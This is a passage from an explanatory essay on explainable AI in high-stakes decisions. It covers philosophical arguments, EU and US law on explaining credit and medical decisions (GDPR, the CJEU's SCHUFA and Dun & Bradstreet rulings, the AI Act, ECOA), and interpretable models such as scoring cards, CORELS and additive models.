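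This is a strong objection to relying on explanations that software generates for single outputs. It is weaker against a duty to publish and defend the rule, because that duty falls on people. A manager who knows she will have to publicly justify penalising certain postcodes may well decide not to.

The law also doesn't require reasons for some serious decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention jurors, who give no reasons but whose deliberations restrain their judgement. If a jury can legitimately convict someone without explaining its verdict, legitimacy cannot strictly require an explanation of every output. It comes much closer to requiring public bodies to explain the purpose and rules of any model they use. The demand on private firms is looser. Huang and Grote suggest that people who apply to a company might want to know how it uses the output, whether it considered race or gender,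 whether the model performs equally well for different groups, and whether the company protects their privacy.

### Answering for a decision

Robbins sets out the following argument in order to criticise it. A doctor who tells a patient that he has a brain tumour is responsible for that diagnosis, even if a model suggested it. She must therefore be able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the model's advice. She can't do so sensibly without knowing what considerations the advice is based on, so she should not adopt it if they are hidden from her. Robbins calls the aim of this argument "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons.

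This explanation is for the decision-maker. A heat map of the parts of a scan that contributed most to the diagnosis may help the doctor even if it means nothing to the patient. Robbins similarly says that an applicant who hears that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her cannot tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but someone who knows lending can. The explanation has to consist of considerations that bear on whether the output was justified. A description of the arithmetic or an appeal to the model's record would not help. For example, if the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, the surgeon's record will not satisfy a nurse who asks why it happened.

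Robbins's main objection is that the duty to explain depends on the decision and its consequences, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother but not why she started dancing, and he doesn't infer that children in general must be explicable. This is a fair criticism of principles that require all AI to be explainable, but not of a requirement limited to high-stakes decisions. Robbins is stricter about those decisions than many defenders of explainability. He thinks that refusing a loan requires an explanation, and concludes that lenders should use rules that a programmer has written out instead of machine learning.

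It can be hard to say which uses are harmless. Robbins describes an algorithm that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. He says that it is 93 per cent accurate, against 73 per cent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He thinks it cannot cause harm, because the operator would have missed the same cases without it. But he adds in a footnote that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the algorithm reports one, and then miss cases they would once have caught. That seems right, and it means that the stakes depend partly on how operators use the algorithm.

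Robbins also argues that explainable machine learning is self-defeating. A loan officer can use an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But then a programmer could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and the lender would not need machine learning. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge things they cannot reduce to rules. Most of us can tell whether someone drives well, or has recognised a cat on the right basis, but nobody finds it easy to write down how to do either.

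Lending exposes a further weakness in Robbins's argument. A loan officer knows that debt matters and height does not, but she doesn't know how many points to deduct for each percentage point of debt. Machine learning supplies those weights from past records. Even so, an explanation of the model's output may not help her much. She can see that it is reasonable to penalise high debt together with a missed payment, but she can't tell from the explanation whether a 30-point penalty should have been 10.

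The decision-maker's ignorance may also wrong the decision subject. Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that they sometimes violate these duties when they use automated systems. Some of these duties concern evidence, and under that heading the paper discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence. Suppose that a computer failure at Ana's bank caused her missed payment, and that she said so on her application. An officer who passes on an unexplained score cannot tell whether anyone or anything has taken this into account.

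Behrends and colleagues conclude that such violations weigh heavily against opaque systems. But if careful testing has shown that an opaque model finds tumours that doctors miss, a doctor may owe it to her patients to use it. The argument from responsibility can therefore be outweighed, unless the decision-maker has no way to tell good advice from bad without understanding the model's output.

### What accuracy leaves out

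Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in 2017 that people need to understand a model when its designers cannot fully specify what they want from it. If a lender's error measure covers repayment but not fairness, someone must be able to examine how the model works and judge whether it is fair.

That person will usually be a developer, an auditor or a regulator, who can fix the model or stop its use. They need to know how the model treats applicants in general, and Ana benefits from their understanding even if she doesn't understand the model herself.

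The philosopher Maya Krishnan objected in 2020 that explainability is only a means to such aims, and that people can often pursue them directly. Discrimination is an example. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb by which US regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspicious if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose Ana's lender applied the same test to its loans and found that it approved 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. The ratio is 45/60, or 75 per cent, so the lender would know to investigate even if nobody understood the model.

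The lender cannot learn from the test whether the difference is justified. To judge that, the lender needs to know what produces the difference, so an explanation becomes useful again. US discrimination law follows the same order, requiring an employer to justify its practice once a troubling pattern appears. Explanation is then the second stage of an inquiry that began with statistics, a smaller role than being a condition for using the model at all.

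Krishnan's approach also works only for aims that people can name and measure, because nobody can test for a fault they haven't thought of. Someone who read the formula behind COMPAS, the bail and parole tool, would notice that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, whereas an auditor who compared error rates between groups might never think to check. The less fully people can state what they want from a decision, the more they can gain from reading the model. They can state it almost completely for aircraft collision avoidance but far less completely for parole, so a parole board has a strong reason to prefer a model that someone can inspect. How much accuracy the board should give up for such a model depends on what the inspection is likely to find.

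## What explanations does the law require?

The European Union and the United States both require particular parties to explain particular things, but neither has a general ban on opaque models in high-stakes decisions. These duties differ so much that a lender can fulfil one and breach another. The main EU laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. The US duties come from separate laws on lending and on medical devices. Australia is adding an explanation duty to its Privacy Act.

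| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What | In which cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the decision, sometimes a credit agency | The decision subject | How it used her data to reach the result | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, on request |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The applicant | The logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | Credit assessments that involve automated processing, on request |
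| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The developer | The organisation that uses the system, and its staff | How to interpret, question and override the output | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The decision subject | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decisions with serious effects that rest on a listed high-risk system |
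| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant | The principal reasons | Refusals of credit |
| US 21st Century Cures Act | The developer | The clinician | The basis of a recommendation | Software that is to escape regulation as a medical device |
| Australian Privacy Act | The organisation | Anyone who reads its privacy policy | The kinds of data and decisions involved | Decisions with significant effects, from 10 December 2026 |

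### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation must also provide such information without being asked, around the time it obtains their data.

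The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, not in those articles. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides courts but creates no rights of its own. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation, as BEUC, the European consumers' federation, recalls in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the debate, it had to decide who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

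The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, began when a bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and argued that the banks made the decisions.

The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, stresses that the ruling rested on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank had made a decision, it would have had to give OQ an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have had no duty to do so. As the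 lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Article 22 now binds the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law covered the scoring.

The phrase "draws strongly" leaves many cases unclear. If loan officers regularly depart from the score after looking at the file, the refusal is not solely automated, and the applicant loses her right to an explanation of the logic behind it. A lender can therefore reduce its duty to explain by involving its staff more. This is fair only if the staff catch the errors that an explanation would have exposed.

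### CK and the ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data counted equally towards it. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

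In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for CK to understand her score. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce it. They said the agency had done its duty, although it had told her nothing more. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

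The information the agency gave CK showed that she had very good credit, but the operator had received an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court suspected that the agency's explanation was false and referred a long list of questions to the CJEU.

In February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively exercise their right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

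The person must be able to understand which of her data the process used, however complex the process is. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this requirement. The judges ruled out both "a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. For a credit profile, they suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender could tell her that it would have approved her with a debt ratio of 30 per cent instead of 45. The objection to formulas probably does not apply to a rule as short as this lender's, which an applicant could read and use.

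The judgment thus requires an explanation to be both true and short. That is easy for a rule with three inputs, but a short explanation of a model with 500 trees has to leave out most of the calculation. The judges did not say how much a lender may simplify before the explanation no longer describes the principles "actually applied".

The CJEU was also cautious about verification. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was accurate. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data through her separate right to see it, and that the agency must explain any difference between the real profile and the one it showed her. It did not give her the other customers' scores, which were the expert's way of checking the formula.

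Austrian law generally excluded access to information when it would compromise a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit an explanation but should not result in a refusal to provide any information. Applicants benefit because the company no longer makes this decision, but they may need a regulator or a judge if the company is stubborn. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's ruling, which the court in Vienna then still had to apply.

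### Lenders under the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. The applicant can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights.

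The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It puts the duty to explain on the lender, even if the lender buys its scores from an agency. Such a lender will therefore need a contract that requires the agency to supply the reasons. It is unclear how detailed the explanation has to be. The CJEU's reading of "logic" in the GDPR is an obvious guide, though the court was interpreting a different law.

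### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The AI Act regulates systems according to risk, and Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, access to public benefits and parts of law enforcement. Most of the Act's duties to explain are meant to inform professionals. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering the systems' capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand those limits, avoid relying on the systems too much, and override or stop them. These articles put into law the argument that people responsible for a decision need to understand the advice behind it, but they give applicants no right to an explanation.

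Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's current text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The organisation that uses the system must provide them if it based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The annex's critical infrastructure systems are exempt. Unlike the GDPR, the article does not require the decision to be solely automated. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, a law firm's text, pairs the article with recital 171, which refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the output, so the article may not cover a decision in which the score was one of many things an officer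 considered.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR applies instead when a decision is fully automated. The Austrian social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), points out in a manual for businesses that Article 86 also does not specify what information the organisation must give. BEUC argues that the CK judgment settles this, because both laws are meant to let people use their other rights and both require something "meaningful". It wants guidelines under which an explanation would enable people to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. That goes well beyond the text, since a bank could give Ana "the main elements of the decision" by telling her that her debts outweighed her income. A bank that bought its system may also know little about the data behind it.

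BEUC is an interested party, but its fear that the article will become a formality is reasonable.

It is also doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general date of application remained 2 August 2026, so Article 86, read alone, has applied since then.

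Other provisions leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to. Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A court might get round this, because Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to those who supply or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. On the most natural reading, a bank that refuses someone a loan today owes them no explanation under Article 86, and it will still owe none in 2028 if it keeps the same model.

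According to a recital of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, the exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a bank could buy an old design in 2029 and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. No provision explicitly delays Article 86 until December 2027, and a court could read the text more generously, but an applicant would be unwise to depend on a court doing so.

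### Matching explanation methods to legal duties

None of these laws specifies a technical method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which methods meet the AI Act's explainability requirements. They chose ten post-hoc methods, each discussed in at least ten of thirty recent surveys, and rated them from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether a method identifies only inputs that influenced the model's output. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers then revised every one against the literature. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires.

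For Article 86, the team required explanation methods to be faithful, robust and simple. A faithful method names every input that mattered and no others. A robust method gives similar explanations for similar cases and resists manipulation, though resisting manipulation has half the weight. A simple method uses few inputs. The team did not require a complete account. A method's overall score is the average of its scores on the three properties, each of which is at most 1. The table gives the results for five of the methods, calculated from the team's ratings and formula.

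| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share in the output for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactual explanations | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A weight for each input, from a simple local imitation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

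SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 and for the technical documentation that developers must prepare under Article 11. The order did not change when the researchers shifted the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2. They did not vary their own ratings in the same way, and those strongly affect the order below first place. With one more point for simplicity, RuleSHAP's overall score would have risen to 0.73, overtaking Anchors. The scores are informed opinions expressed as numbers, which no applicant or judge helped produce, and Sovrano and colleagues say they do not prove compliance.

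The ranking also shows how much the best method depends on the law. SHAP could show Ana that her debt ratio contributed most to a refusal, which might well count as a main element of the decision under Article 86. It would not show her that a ratio of 30 would have been enough for approval. DiCE produces that kind of statement, which the CJEU suggested under the GDPR. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view after deriving requirements from data protection, company and product liability law in the EU and Germany. It concludes that each area of law requires different properties and that current methods fully satisfy none of them. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in indicating how confident one can be in an explanation.

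### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning was common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The duty covers both human and automated decisions. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is insufficient.

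The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be ones the lender actually used. A lender may not tick the closest item on the sample form if the form does not list the real reason. The duty is otherwise modest. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

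Lenders also have some freedom in picking the principal reasons. Under the commentary, they may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose the averages at Ana's lender were as follows, leaving aside the joint penalty.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
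|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −15 | +10 |
| Debt ratio | −30 | −10 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −5 | −2 |

Compared with people who just passed, Ana lost the most points on her debt ratio (20) and none on her income. Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her income, also 20, and the fewest on her debt ratio. A notice based on either comparison would be lawful, and both would describe the same refusal by the same rule. But an applicant trying to improve her chances would act differently depending on which notice she received.

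In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars that applied these rules to machine learning. In the first, it said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, but lenders' duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and would remain. In effect, the US has made explainability a condition for using a model in consumer lending, but it requires much less explanation than the CJEU does.

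### Clinicians in the US, and Australia's privacy policies

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so a model that finds tumours on scans is still a device, however clearly it shows the basis for its findings.

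The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance in January 2026. Under the revision, it does not intend to enforce medical device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, which still include independent review.

An opaque diagnostic model is legal in the US, but its developer has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. A clinician's understanding and a regulator's scrutiny are thus alternatives under US law, whereas under the CJEU's reading of the GDPR, a company cannot avoid explaining its model by testing it.

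Australian law requires much less. From 10 December 2026, an organisation's privacy policy must state which kinds of personal information its computer programs use and which kinds of significant decisions those programs make or substantially contribute to. The rule does not require organisations to explain individual decisions.

### What Ana could demand

In the EU, Ana's most useful step would be to request her data under the GDPR, which she can do whether or not a person took part in the decision. The lender normally has a month to reply. The reply would show the mistyped debt ratio, and once the lender had corrected that figure she would qualify for the loan.

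If the figure had been right, the Consumer Credit Directive would entitle her to an explanation and a review, even if an officer had made the decision. The GDPR would give her a separate right if the refusal was automatic. She could reasonably expect to learn that a ratio of 30 would have been enough. If the lender wanted to keep the joint penalty secret, it would have to show the rule to the authority or a court, which would decide whether she could see it. Article 86 would probably not give her a right to an explanation yet.

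In the US, the lender would have to send her its principal reasons, perhaps "excessive obligations in relation to income" and a past missed payment. She might not see the figure of 45, the cut-off or the joint penalty. She knows her debts are modest, so she might suspect a mistake and call the lender. If the lender had relied on a credit report, she could also get a free copy and dispute any errors in it. But the clerk's mistake is in the lender's own file, which Regulation B does not entitle her to see.

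## Can the model itself be simple enough to understand?

A refusal is much easier to explain if it comes from a rule as short as the one Ana's lender uses, so some researchers want developers to build readable models from the start. Whether this is practical depends on how readable such models are and how much accuracy they lose.

### Points cards

A scoring system is a short list of items, each worth a whole number of points, that a person can add up. Mathematically, it is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights. The lender's rule becomes one with a little rearranging.

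| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Every applicant | 630 |
| Each thousand of income | +2 |
| Each percentage point of the debt ratio | −2 |
| Each missed payment | −20 |
| Debt ratio above 40 with a missed payment | −30 |
| Needed for approval | 620 |

Ana gets 630 + 70 − 90 − 20 − 30 = 560, as before. The joint penalty has its own line, so the rest is still a simple sum.

People wrote such cards by hand long before machine learning. Rudin mentions one from 1928 for predicting parole violations, on which being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" counted against a prisoner. A readable model can be a bad one, but anyone who reads this card can see what to object to.

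Algorithms can now choose the items and points from past cases. One of them, RiskSLIM, looks for the card with the lowest value of

average error + λ × number of items

where every weight is a whole number from −10 to 10. The number λ is the price of an extra item, so a higher λ gives a shorter card. The search is hard because 20 candidate features allow 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, different cards. RiskSLIM avoids checking them all, and finds the best card or one close to it within minutes if there aren't too many features. A doctor who worked with Rudin had spent months trying to build one by hand.

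One RiskSLIM card predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison, using five items about age and past arrests. A 22-year-old with two past arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for being under 25, and a total of 2 means a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record gets one point for the arrests but loses one for age, and a total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent.

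### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that fits decides the case. An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
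3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of past cases that the list gets wrong, plus λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is worth including only if it corrects at least one case in a hundred. Older methods add one condition at a time, choosing whichever helps most at each step, and according to Rudin they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS finds the best list overall, and did so in less than a minute on the Florida data.

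Decision trees have the same problem, and newer algorithms similarly search for the best small tree. A tree would handle the lender's joint penalty well, since it can test the debt ratio and then missed payments. It would handle the rest of the rule badly, because an extra thousand of income offsets an extra percentage point on the debt ratio, and each test in a tree compares only one feature with one threshold. The tree could only approximate this trade-off with a long series of tests. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that trees also become large and cumbersome when there are many features.

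### Additive models

The lender's card gives two points for every extra thousand of income, however much the applicant already earns. In reality, extra income might matter a great deal to a poor borrower and hardly at all to a rich one. A generalised additive model allows for this by replacing each fixed weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of a yes. The link function g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added. For probabilities, that scale is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant b sets the average level, and each f is the curve for one feature. The horizontal axis of a curve shows the person's value for that feature, and the vertical axis shows how much that value contributes. Positive contributions raise the prediction and negative ones lower it.

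Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Age contributes about −0.27 to the log odds of death up to the age of 50, and its contribution then climbs to +0.35 at 86. Roughly one patient in ten died, which corresponds to log odds of −2.2. If a patient's other contributions cancel out, a 40-year-old therefore has log odds of −2.47, or a 7.8 per cent risk of death, and an 86-year-old has log odds of −1.85, or a 13.6 per cent risk.

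A plain additive model cannot represent the lender's joint penalty, because the penalty depends on two features at once. Caruana and colleagues' method first fits a curve for each feature, then selects pairs of features that account for the remaining errors. Each pair gets its own term, f(x₁, x₂), which a reader can view as a heat map. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in addition to its 46 single-feature terms. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a popular program for building such models.

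Reading the curves can also reveal faults in the data. When the researchers investigated the odd shape of the heart rate curve, they found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated heart rates in this range as normal and entered them as zero, as they did for patients whose heart rate nobody had measured.

### Why asthma lowered the predicted risk

In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to use machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But another method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

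The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The records showed how likely patients were to die after the usual treatment, but doctors needed to know how likely they were to die without it. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent home patients whom intensive care had been saving.

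Testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the mistake. The asthma patients in those records had received the same care as those in the training data, so the asthma rule would have made the predictions more accurate. Someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to see that it was wrong.

The project's researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

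Caruana and colleagues' additive model found the same asthma pattern twenty years later. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, adds heart disease to this list and says that the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned nothing about chest pain or heart disease. Someone who read only that system's rules and removed the one about asthma would have missed the other patterns.

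An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it. Deleting it makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, which still understates the danger. Redrawing it requires a number that cannot be estimated from the records, because they contain too few untreated patients with asthma. The doctors could therefore see from the readable model where they had to use their own judgement.

### Readable models that are too long to read

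Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms. Reading the graph of every term, at a minute each, would take about 74 hours. The researchers instead looked at three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that no type of model is readable merely because of its form. A tree with thousands of branches or a linear model with thousands of weights may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Lipton distinguished three properties, which Sokol and Flach summarise. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation, and decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense by itself. It has algorithmic transparency if a person can understand the procedure that produced it.

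The lender's card is simulatable. The readmission model is decomposable, so a doctor can look up how a particular drug affects its prediction, but nobody could calculate a whole prediction by hand in a reasonable time. Decomposability is enough for some purposes. An auditor searching for another problem like the asthma one can inspect suspicious terms one at a time, and a patient may only need the few terms that affected her most. A defendant who wants to check the whole calculation needs a much smaller model.

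Researchers often cap a model's size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited its decision trees to six questions in a row, because deeper trees would typically have had hundreds or thousands of branching points and endings. A tree of that depth can still have 64 endings, though any one applicant answers at most six questions.

A short model does not always make sense to its readers. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, give the example of a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even ones, which is easy to apply but not believable. They also collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 people on how plausible various rules were. People did not prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they slightly preferred longer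 ones. The study measured how convincing people found the rules, not whether they could use them correctly.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The pneumonia doctors accepted a less accurate model in order to have one they could read. Rudin argues that people seldom need to make that sacrifice, and that for high-stakes decisions they should stop adding explanations to opaque models. The argument goes roughly as follows:

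1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. Someone who relies on the explanation will therefore sometimes be misled about the model, which is dangerous when the stakes are high.
3. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or past arrests, there is usually an interpretable model of about the same accuracy.
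4. Therefore, developers should use that model instead.

The third step matters most, because an imperfect explanation of a much more accurate model might still be the best option available.

Rudin's best-known evidence is the CORELS list above. On the Florida data, its three rules had rates of correct and mistaken predictions similar to those of COMPAS, the secret tool with more than 130 inputs. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS but a weak test of complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning method. As Rudin acknowledges, it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as accurately as interpretable ones.

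The credit-scoring company FICO provided a more direct test in 2018, when it held a competition to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and they won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data. This result comes from one dataset and was reported by a prizewinner, but Ana's lender would use the same kind of data.

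Rudin also argues that people can make a model more accurate if they are able to read it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on any fixed dataset. The engineers improved performance much more by reading the results, noticing errors and false assumptions in the records, and preparing the data again. Comparisons on fixed datasets don't measure this improvement.

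There is a theoretical reason to expect simple, accurate models to be common. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past applicants and it correctly predicts the outcome for 90 per cent of them. Chance could move that figure by about two percentage points in either direction, so the lender can't clearly tell from the data whether this model is more accurate than many others. Rudin calls the collection of models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Its models may treat the same applicant differently, which raises a separate fairness problem.

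The argument shows only that an accurate simple model is likely to exist. With a lot of data and a complicated pattern, few models may come close to the best, and all of them may be complicated. The argument also provides no method for finding a simple one. Rudin accepts that building interpretable models takes more computing, more skill and more knowledge of the subject, but considers a flawed decision worse than the extra work.

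A company that sells predictions may have little reason to offer an interpretable model, since few customers would keep paying for three rules they could copy down. Rudin therefore suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

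### The cost in accuracy

Many people agreed with Rudin that using a simple model meant losing little accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that most algorithms predict about equally well from tables of data. Newer benchmarks give this view less support.

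In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. They tested 16 kinds of model on these datasets, including boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and large neural networks pre-trained on many other tables. Only the EBM and a linear model were of the readable kinds described above.

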